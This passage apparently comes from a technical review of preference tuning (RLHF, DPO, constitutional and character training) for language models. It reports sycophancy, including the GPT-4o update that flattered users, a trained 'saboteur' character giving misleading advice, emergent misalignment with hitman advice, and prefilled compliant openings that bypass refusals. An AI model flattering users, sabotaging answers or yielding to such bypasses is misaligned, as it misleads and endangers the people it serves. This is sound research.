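The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from π, and D is the KL divergence of π from the reference. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging. Without the penalty, the model could drift to responses unlike any the raters saw, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps responses varied.

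This problem has an exact solution. Define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r and putting the result into the objective gives

β log Z(x) − β · D(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*, which makes it zero.

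For example, suppose the model can give only a flat answer or a hedged one, and the reference model gives them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The flat answer has reward 0, the hedged one has reward 1, and β is 0.5. The flat answer then has a weight of 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 and the hedged one a weight of 0.2 × e² = 1.48. Dividing by their sum, 2.28, gives probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65. This solution scores 0.41 after subtracting the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A model that always hedged would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.80, for a score of 0.20, and the unchanged reference model also scores 0.20. If β were 0.1, the solution would be to hedge more than 99.9% of the time.

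The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a response with zero probability under that model stays at zero. Preference tuning therefore makes existing behaviour more or less common, and developers usually introduce new behaviour by supervised fine-tuning first.

No one can add up the weights of all possible responses, so developers approximate the solution by reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the software subtracts β log(π / π_ref) from the score. An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation, which InstructGPT used) then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The developer has to run up to four networks: the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and a value network that predicts the expected score.

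### Removing the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip most of this machinery. Solved for the reward, the formula for π* becomes

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The Z term is the same for both responses and cancels. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

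−log σ(β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

In DPO, the log-ratio of the probabilities that the model and its reference model assign to a response serves as the reward. Training needs only these probabilities and a dataset of comparisons.

Suppose the preferred response in a pair has a log-ratio of +2, which means the model is about 7.4 times as likely to write it as the reference model is. The rejected response has a log-ratio of −1, which makes the model about 0.37 times as likely to write it. With β = 0.1, the scaled difference is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) = 0.574, the loss is −ln(0.574), or about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69.

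The gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is

−β · σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)]

where r̂ is β times the log-ratio. Training steps in the opposite direction, which pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down. The factor in front controls the size of the push. It is 0.5 at the start and 0.43 in the example, approaches zero once the model separates the pair by a wide margin, and approaches 1 if the model ranks the pair badly wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model's text degenerate.

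### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the winner loses probability. Suppose that training changes a model as follows:

| Response | Reference | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 20% | 10% |
| Rejected | 20% | 1% |
| Everything else | 60% | 89% |

With β = 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.58, although the model now produces the preferred response half as often. Researchers call this drop in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement or probability displacement, and many have observed it in practice. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep reducing the loss by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the preferred one. Its experiments also confirm that probability moves to responses outside the training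 data. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the probability tends to move to those that were already likely, so faults left by supervised fine-tuning can grow.

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response along with that of the rejected one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) attributes this partly to pairs of similar responses. Two responses that share most of their words also share most of what determines their probabilities, so lowering the probability of one often lowers that of the other. The paper proposes multiplying the rejected response's reward by a number between 0 and 1, which weakens the push to lower its probability. If this account is right, training on dispositions is especially prone to the problem, because the cleanest pair for teaching a hedge is two responses identical apart from the hedge.

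In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) identify the penalty itself as another cause. The KL divergence sums t log t over all responses, weighted by their reference probabilities, where t is a response's new probability divided by its reference probability. A data set usually contains two responses per prompt, and the researchers prove that a penalty covering only those two gives the same DPO loss. The function t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than at 1. So under the narrower penalty, the best solution cuts every response in the data to at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the data has at least as high a reward.

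This result for an idealised problem shows that the DPO loss does not rule out displacement. The proposed replacement, ½(log t)², is lowest at t = 1. Pipano and colleagues report that it reduced displacement in tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and performed about as well as DPO.

Training should sometimes make a preferred response less likely. In the exact RLHF solution, a response loses probability whenever its reward is below β log Z(x), a kind of average reward over everything the reference model might generate. A mediocre response should therefore become less likely, even if it beat a terrible one. But the comparisons used in DPO contain no information about whether the responses that gain probability are any better.

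### Online and offline training

DPO in its original form is offline, because the developer collects all the comparisons before training starts. RLHF with PPO is online, because the model writes new responses throughout training and the reward model scores them. If an online model starts to favour a strange response that was not among the comparisons, it will soon produce that response, receive a low score and move away from it. An offline model doesn't get this correction, because its own new responses are not scored during training.

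The first comparisons nevertheless favoured DPO. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of film reviews better than PPO and matched or beat it at summarising posts and answering single questions. Later work supports online training. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta compared offline DPO with versions that regularly drew new pairs from the current model, and with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method. On mathematics problems and open-ended instructions, the online methods performed about equally well and all clearly beat offline DPO.

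Fresh responses therefore seem to be the important difference, since DPO did as well as reinforcement learning once it had them. Generating and scoring those responses is the expensive part, so offline DPO still appeals to people training a character or a very small model on a limited budget. Online training also depends more on the scorer, which may be a reward model or a program that checks answers. A model that keeps sampling will eventually find responses that the scorer overrates, and training will make them common.

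### Written principles in place of raters

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and they record what raters liked but not why. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model makes the comparisons by applying written principles. Anthropic later used a variant to give its Claude models a character. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* quotes Amanda Askell, who worked on the traits at Anthropic, describing the method. She wrote descriptions of the traits, some short and some detailed. The model then generated questions users might ask that were relevant to a trait, wrote several responses to each, and ranked the responses by how well they fitted the description. These rankings replaced human comparisons.

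People still write the principles and check the results. Askell said the process used no human data, but Lambert also quotes Anthropic's statement that researchers closely check how each trait changes the model. The main advantage is that a developer can read the standard and change it, for example by adding a principle that forbids flattery. If human raters reward flattery, that standard isn't written down anywhere. However, the method replaces the raters' biases with those of the judge model, such as the sensitivity to length that Contreras found, and training could easily pass these on to the trained model.

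A newer variant scores each response against criteria written for the specific conversation. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the example of a user who asks whether a medical trial the model cited earlier is real. The criteria require the model to retract the claim clearly, avoid invented citations and offer only claims the user can check. Raters who only compared two responses might reward a confident tone instead.

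The laboratories' documents describe mixtures of these methods but leave out most of the detail. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that post-training aimed at behaviour in line with the values in Claude's constitution. It adds that paid workers help by "preference selection", so human comparisons are still used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on responses written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning. The reward signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published specification of good behaviour, and whether users like the response. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra attributes better alignment to changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading of responses during reinforcement learning, but does not explain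 what changed in the grading. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of a current model's character comes from human preferences and how much from written rules.

### How agreement becomes a disposition

Sycophancy is the best-studied case of a disposition that developers did not intend. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the effect from the formula for π*. Consider a user who states a false belief. Let p be the probability that the reference model agrees, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over its corrections. (They write β for the inverse of the β used here.) Training then changes the probability of agreement by

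p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

The earlier example also works with agreement in place of the hedge. If the reference model agrees with probability p = 0.2 and agreeing has a reward advantage of 1, tuning raises the probability of agreement from 20% to 65%. If the reference model agrees only 1% of the time, the same reward advantage raises it to about 7%. This implies that a model is most vulnerable to this shift when it is unsure, which is also when a user most needs an honest answer.

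Reward models learn to favour agreement because human raters favour it. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, they took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The responses came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, so they may differ in quality from those a model would write without that instruction.

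A second experiment tested whether these scores predict behaviour. The researchers drew N responses from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement with the user's mistake rose on prompts where agreeing earned a higher reward and fell on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before. In principle, DPO has the same problem, because it learns from the same comparisons and is designed to reach the same solution.

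Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. They prove that a penalty of β log(m₁ / m₀), applied when m₁ exceeds m₀, stops agreement from rising and otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible. In the example, the penalty equals 1, which cancels the advantage. They did not test this method, which requires a program that can reliably detect agreement, including agreement expressed through hints or selective framing.

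### The GPT-4o update

The most prominent case of sycophancy came from an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to the company, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

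OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Its fuller account of 2 May describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

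OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Automated evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' response, which was poor evidence because the suspected fault was a tendency to win users' approval.

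OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and did not publish results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal. The explanation is still plausible, and it fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy is greater when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, because that person may hold the mistaken belief that the response agrees with. Thumbs ratings come from users judging their own conversations, whereas hired raters judge other people's.

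### Other side effects

GPT-4o's sycophancy supports the broader criticism that developers cannot use preference tuning to set one disposition without changing others as a side effect. The reward applies to a whole response, so training reinforces everything that high-scoring responses have in common, including features nobody noticed.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such feature. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. The company offered users a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Its system prompt called for playful language, and developers had trained the model with a reward for following it. OpenAI found that this reward scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than others to the same problem in 76.2% of data sets.

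The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Model-written responses containing the words then entered the data for later supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy personality, used the words even more often, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product's prompt to suppress them. The case shows that a reward tied to one prompt can change behaviour under others, although the change here, more mentions of goblins, was a matter of style.

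Training can also spread behaviour that developers want. Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and generated conversations that tested them in 12 fields. They then trained two models with the same amount of computation, one on standard reinforcement learning data and the other on the same data with 5% replaced by the new conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was better by a statistically significant margin on 30 evaluations and worse by one on three. When the replacement data covered only health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks.

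The critics are therefore right that trained behaviour spreads, but the spread is not necessarily accidental or harmful. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained all 15 traits together, so it is still unclear whether a developer can change one disposition without changing the others. They also found that scores on different alignment evaluations correlated only weakly across OpenAI's models, at 0.11 on average, so a model that does well on one evaluation will not necessarily do well on another. OpenAI tested its own models and built some of the evaluations itself, so an outside replication would be useful.

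Preference tuning can have the side effect of worsening calibration, which matters for admitting uncertainty. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. The formula for π* suggests one way this can happen. Suppose a calibrated model gives its top answer a probability of 60% on many questions and is right on 60% of them. Raters who cannot check the facts may prefer the more familiar answer, which is often the model's top answer too. If that answer's reward is 1 higher than the alternatives' and β = 0.5, its probability rises from 60% to 92%, but it is still right only 60% of the time.

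Rewarding well-placed doubt can have the opposite effect. In the experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues, scores improved on all seven traits they tested directly, including truthfulness and openness about the model's own thinking. But those scores measure what a model writes, not how accurate its probabilities are.

The broadest evidence of an unintended change comes from *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, and measured how much probability models gave to the participants' actual responses. Models predicted people less well after post-training in almost every comparison, across three model families. The average decline was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained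 to reason step by step. In the Qwen family, the decline grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models became better at predicting people.

Binz and colleagues found that post-training also lowered accuracy, or how often a model's most likely prediction matched the participants' responses. Overconfidence alone cannot explain this, because sharpening a model's probabilities leaves its most likely prediction unchanged. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses in experiments, predicted people better even on new tasks (an effect of 0.28), so the decline is not inevitable.

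The study compares models before and after all of post-training, so it does not isolate the effect of preference tuning. Some of the change is deliberate, because people make systematic errors in reasoning and developers train assistants to avoid them. Although this may improve a model as an assistant, being less human-like makes it a worse substitute for people in simulated experiments.

### The first few tokens

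Another criticism is that preference tuning changes behaviour only superficially. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety-tuned models responding to harmful requests differed from their untuned versions mostly in the first few tokens, where the tuned model begins a refusal. An untuned model also tended to refuse if the researchers wrote the opening of a refusal for it, and a tuned model often complied if it was given the first few words of a compliant response. A small amount of further fine-tuning could undo the safety training, largely by changing those first tokens.

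The mathematics of RLHF helps to explain this pattern. For a single token v after some text h, the ideal solution is

π*(v | h) ∝ π_ref(v | h) · E_ref[exp(r/β) | h, v]

The second factor is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's possible completions of the response after v. Once a response has opened with "I can't help with that", nearly all completions receive a similar reward. The factor is then almost the same for every possible next token, so training barely changes their probabilities.

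A model that fully optimised the training objective would still switch to a refusal after starting to comply with a harmful request, because stopping there earns a higher reward than carrying on. Training rarely gets that far. A model that almost always opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so it gets little training in recovering from one. This suggests a gap in the training examples more than a limit of the method. Qi and colleagues therefore added examples in which a response starts to comply and then turns into a refusal, which made the models harder to attack.

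More recent results also suggest that safety training can be made harder to bypass or undo. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, including over longer stretches of work, and credits new training techniques that it does not describe. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. Afterwards, the model trained on beneficial traits scored higher on alignment evaluations than the other, and its scores had fallen less, though the researchers could not isolate the reason.

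The evidence for shallow training mostly concerns refusals, which a model can make in its opening words. But to admit uncertainty, a model may need to flag one doubtful claim several paragraphs into a long answer. Raters who skim only the opening of each response could easily reward a model that just learns to begin with "I may be mistaken".

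## Trained traits compared with prompted and steered ones

To find out whether training produces a more stable trait than prompting does, researchers have to give the same model the same trait both ways and test both versions under the same pressure. The most detailed public comparison also includes activation steering, which leaves the context and weights unchanged.

### Activation steering

Many traits correspond roughly to directions in the space of a model's activations. To find the direction for admitting doubt, a developer runs the model on the same questions twice, once with instructions that call for doubt and once with instructions that call for certainty, and records the activations h at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the averages:

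v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

During generation, software replaces h at that layer with h + λv at every token. λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes the model the other way. Steering takes up no context and adds very little computation, which would suit a phone. However, Sadasivan's interventions on the attention heads of very small models failed. Researchers also use the vectors for monitoring, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) cites work that used them to detect changes of character caused by fine-tuning.

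Steering's main drawback is that it makes the rest of the response worse. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score the responses from 0 to 100. Steering produced personality traits about as strongly as prompting did (90.8 against 87.9). For imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51.4 against prompting's 89.1, probably because a vector cannot supply the facts of someone's life. As the steering strength λ rose, the trait grew stronger and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Over all trials, steered responses averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 80 for prompted ones. The steered average may include strengths no developer would choose, so it probably overstates the loss at a sensible setting.

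### The Open Character Training method

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version of the character training that companies such as Anthropic use in *Open Character Training* (November 2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt each of 11 characters. Eight mostly concern manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three concern values: "flourishing" (candid and devoted to the good of humanity), loving, and misaligned (a saboteur whose harmful advice looks helpful).

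The developer starts by writing a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous character begins "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The constitution Anthropic published in 2023 instead phrased its principles as instructions for choosing between two responses.

The student model then learns the character by DPO from a larger teacher, GLM 4.5 Air. The teacher answers each question with a system prompt that contains the constitution and an instruction to express the traits without mentioning them. Its answers become the preferred responses, and the student's answers to the same questions, given without that prompt, become the rejected ones. The researchers leave the system prompt out of the training data, so the student learns to answer without it roughly as the teacher did with it.

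The questions come from LIMA, a general collection of instructions, and from a new set designed to bring out each statement in the constitution. For each character, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter of rank 64 on about 6 million tokens. They also added a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response. They did this to improve generalisation, but the term should also counteract plain DPO's tendency to make preferred responses less likely.

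The final stage is supervised fine-tuning on text that the student writes about itself. With the constitution back in its system prompt, the student answers ten questions about its character 1,000 times each, including a request for a long biography in the style of Wikipedia. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself, half on any subject and half with an invitation to reflect. The researchers then remove the constitution again and train the student on all 12,000 transcripts, about 8 million tokens. They hope this text adds detail missing from the constitution. For example, the nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

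### Telling the model to drop its role

Maiya and colleagues first tested whether a user could instruct the model to drop its character. They took 500 ordinary prompts and added one of eight instructions, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A small classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters each response belonged to. The researchers scored the classifier by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of a character's responses and makes few false matches.

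Prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steered versions of Llama and Gemma mostly kept their characters, but steered Qwen did not. The fully trained models had the highest average score.

This result supports training, but one of the test's instructions puts prompts at a disadvantage that has little to do with how deeply a model has learned a trait. It tells the model to ignore any previous stylistic instructions, which cancels a system prompt, while a trained model has no earlier instruction to ignore. Another instruction asks for the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, so a model that stays sarcastic has disregarded a reasonable request. This persistence may suit a company that wants a consistent character but not a user who wants a plain answer.

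### Staying in character on the second turn

In another test, the original model answers a question in its usual manner, the user writes "Tell me more", and the trained model writes the next response. It has to take up its character even though the context contains a reply without it. The researchers compared F1 scores before and after the final stage of training:

| Model | DPO only | DPO and self-written text |
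|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The improvement is large in all three models, but its cause is uncertain. Full training uses more than twice as many tokens as DPO alone, and the researchers did not train a comparison model on another 8 million tokens of the teacher's responses, so the extra training may matter more than the self-reflection. They also did not run this test on prompted or steered models, so it cannot show that training works better than prompting or steering. The test covers only two turns, whereas Luz de Araujo and colleagues watched prompted characters fade over more than 100 rounds.

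### Coherence and the steering baseline

To compare quality, Maiya and colleagues showed GLM 4.5 Air pairs of responses to the same prompt and asked which was more coherent, given the character. They kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order. These are the shares of comparisons that the fully trained model won:

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
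|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Gemma's result against prompting is only about one standard error above 50%, so it shows no clear advantage for training. The researchers noticed that prompted Gemma played its characters with less exaggeration than the other two models did. Gemma is also the smallest of the three, so a small model does not necessarily need training to play a character coherently.

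Better steering might also have narrowed the gap. Maiya and colleagues set the steering strength by hand, and needed values of 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma to get similar behaviour. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed vector with a small trained network that reads a description of the trait and calculates how to change each activation. The tests covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and counted only settings at which coherence averaged at least 75 out of 100. Across three models, average trait scores reached 75 to 86, compared with 42 to 68 for simple added vectors.

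Most of the improvement on Qwen and Gemma came from the evil trait. On Qwen, simple vectors were slightly better than the network for sycophancy and clearly better for hallucination. Jin and colleagues also measured how strongly each trait appeared at different settings, so they could request a particular level. For levels within the network's range, the average result on new questions missed the target by about 5 or 6 points. They compared their network with other steering methods, but not with character training.

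The choice between prompting and steering can affect safety as well as quality. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a persona's safety ranking can differ between the two methods, depending on the model.

### Effects on benchmarks

Maiya and colleagues ran five standard benchmarks on the flourishing, loving and misaligned characters and concluded that only the misaligned one lost a notable amount of capability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, misaligned Llama scored 53.9%, down from 67.4%. Some of that loss was intended, because the misaligned character's constitution calls for plausible but misleading answers.

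Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and to 47.4% with the loving one. Both falls are well outside the sampling error. The same two models gained more than ten points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, so training did not make them worse in general. Llama's TruthfulQA score fell by three points or less with these characters, and Gemma's rose slightly. A developer who trains a kind or candid character should therefore check whether the model has become less truthful.

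### The shared judge and the choice of traits

GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge of coherence. Every preferred response in the DPO data came from GLM and every rejected one from the student, so training could teach GLM's writing style along with the character. If GLM favours prose like its own, its judgements would be biased towards the trained models. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend human raters and other judges. Gemma was trained with the same teacher, so the near tie on Gemma suggests that any bias is not overwhelming.

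The classifier in the two persistence tests avoids this problem, but it can recognise most of the characters from their wording. When asked where to buy steroids, the trained versions of Llama all declined to help, one with a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger and another with a metaphor about rivers. Sarcasm and metaphor can appear in almost any sentence, so they are easy to train and detect. The remorseful model apologises constantly, which the classifier would count as success. None of these experiments tested whether a trained trait appears only in the responses that need it, as an admission of doubt should.

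Another experiment measured the models' choices instead of their wording. The researchers gave a model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without revealing which. GLM identified the choice, and 25,000 trials produced a ranking of about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The models also became less likely to choose opposing traits, although the constitutions describe only the desired behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, but the experiment relied on the same judge, and the traits mostly describe manners of speaking.

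Other researchers have since applied character training to risk aversion, a trait that affects what a model chooses. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that the method was useful and had minor effects on most other indicators, including power-seeking. Gemma improved only after more than about 2 million tokens of training, so a short run that fails may not predict the result of a longer one. The paper also suggests that first-person statements might work well because "I am risk-averse" is evidence about a whole character, whereas a rule of the form "whenever X, I do Y" applies to one situation. This explanation takes the idea that a model uses its prompt to infer who is writing and extends it to training.

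### Training on first-person reactions

If first-person text is evidence about a character, training on it could teach a model more than the text states. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this using predictions from Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Beck, a belief about oneself shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what they notice, how they explain events and whether they keep trying. The study used three pairs of opposite beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable.

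GPT-4o wrote about 343 short replies per belief, reacting to everyday situations, such as a late bus, from that belief's point of view. The questions and system prompt were the same for all six sets, and the replies almost never named the belief. The researchers trained a separate LoRA adapter on each set, in ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

The study then used a clinician-written questionnaire with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one per belief. The reply with the highest average log-probability per token counted as the model's choice. On types of question that the training data did not cover, such as why an event happened, the trained belief's share of choices rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from 16.7%. Training on neutral replies did not produce this shift. Presenting the original training sentences as examples on a therapy worksheet, instead of as the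 model's own replies, reduced the shift by at most half.

The main behavioural test added the option "I don't know" to 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The incapable and capable versions of each model got about equally many questions right without that option. On the questions that both got right, they gave "I don't know" these average probabilities:

| Model | Incapable | Capable |
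|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (three training runs) | 9.8–12.9% | 3.1–4.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% |

A few hundred remarks about everyday life made the incapable version about three to six times as likely to withhold an answer it knew. This is a poor way to teach a model to admit uncertainty, because the difference in doubt between the two versions was about the same whether or not the model knew the answer. That makes the doubt more like a verbal habit than a warning of error. The difference was 6.8 to 15.8 points over all questions and 6.7 to 16.7 points on questions that both versions could answer.

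Wu and colleagues also told each model that its answers to 100 mathematics problems were wrong. The incapable version gave 9.2 to 13.9 points more probability than the capable one to replies that stopped instead of trying again. In Qwen3-8B, this effect was specific to beliefs about competence, since the gap between the worthless and worthy versions was only 1.9 points. In Llama and Gemma, that gap was 11.1 to 12.5 points, nearly as large as the competence gap, so a generally negative self-view may explain most of the effect in those two models.

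In both behavioural tests, the researchers measured the probability of prewritten replies rather than having the models generate text. They also compared versions with opposite beliefs, so the gaps do not show how far either version had moved from the untrained model.

### The same belief in a prompt

Wu and colleagues also put the beliefs into prompts for untrained models, using a single sentence, a description of 58 to 84 words, or the description followed by some of the training examples. The table gives the gap between the incapable and capable versions in percentage points. For prompted models, it gives the range across the sentence, the description, and the description with 16 examples.

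| Model | "I don't know", trained | "I don't know", prompted | Stopping, trained | Stopping, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 2.5–4.4 | 12.8 | 4.4–10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 | 0.7–2.2 | 9.2 | 2.0–2.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.9 | 7.0–13.4 | 11.7 | 12.5–33.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.8 | 4.4–8.5 | 11.8 | 8.4–13.7 |

Neither prompting nor training is stronger in every case. The researchers tested four behaviours in these four models and judged that a prompt reproduced the effect of training in 14 of the 16 combinations, with both exceptions on Qwen3-8B. For giving up on hard problems, a one-sentence prompt had a larger effect than training in all four models, with gaps of 21 to 34 points for the prompt and 10 to 21 for training.

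Training has a clearer advantage when the setting changes. The training examples used a system prompt that described an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. The models kept 44–88% of the shift on the questionnaire when they had no system prompt or the usual one for a helpful assistant, whereas a belief induced only by a prompt would disappear when that prompt was removed.

Although the trained belief persisted without its prompt, it responded poorly to circumstances. The researchers asked Llama simply to "Say something" and subtracted each reply's score in that setting from its score in the questionnaire. This reduced the shift from over 20 points to 6.1, and the shift was no longer specific to the trained belief. Most of what the model had learned was a tendency to prefer certain replies whatever had happened.

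### How narrowly trained behaviour spreads

Emergent misalignment is a more alarming kind of spread, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on code with security flaws had this effect. Maiya and colleagues quote one such model advising a user to hire a hitman because the user was fed up with their husband.

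Wu and colleagues trained adapters to instil beliefs in Llama-3.1-8B, and these changed its behaviour on unrelated tasks without making it malicious. On general questions, the model gave at most one misaligned answer in 800 with each belief adapter, and none in 800 without an adapter. With adapters that other researchers had trained on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers was 17.4% for risky financial advice, 9.5% for dangerous advice on extreme sports and 8.9% for bad medical advice.

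In November 2026, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, showed that the amount of spread often follows a simple law. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice or sycophantic replies in a single domain, varying the learning rate and other settings. They then measured p_in, the share of responses that showed the behaviour in the training domain, and p_out, the share in a different domain. The two are related approximately by

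probit(p_out) = α + β · probit(p_in)

The probit of a probability is the value with that much of the standard normal curve's area to its left. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The slope β sets how quickly the behaviour grows in the other domain as the model learns it in the first. The intercept α sets the behaviour's level in the other domain when p_in is 50%.

For each pair of domains, the researchers fitted one line to the results from all five models. The fit is usually expressed as R², the share of the variation that a line explains. It was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs in the main analysis, and 0.97 for the spread of unsafe advice from medicine to do-it-yourself repairs. In a harder test, they fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth:

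| Result on the held-out model | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Median R² | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tests with R² below zero | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
| Median error in the predicted rate | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |

An R² below zero means that the line predicted worse than the held-out model's own average would have. The lowest value was −6.81, for OLMo-3-7B, in a case where its rates barely changed between runs. The law gives a useful rough forecast, but an error of ten points is too large for the forecast to establish that a model almost never gives unsafe advice. A developer also has to fine-tune and test other models on the same two domains before using the line to make predictions.

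The measured rates also depend heavily on the judge. Under the main judge's instructions, 25.4% of responses counted as unsafe, compared with 4.3% of the same responses under a stricter standard from Betley and colleagues. The relationship remained approximately linear under both.

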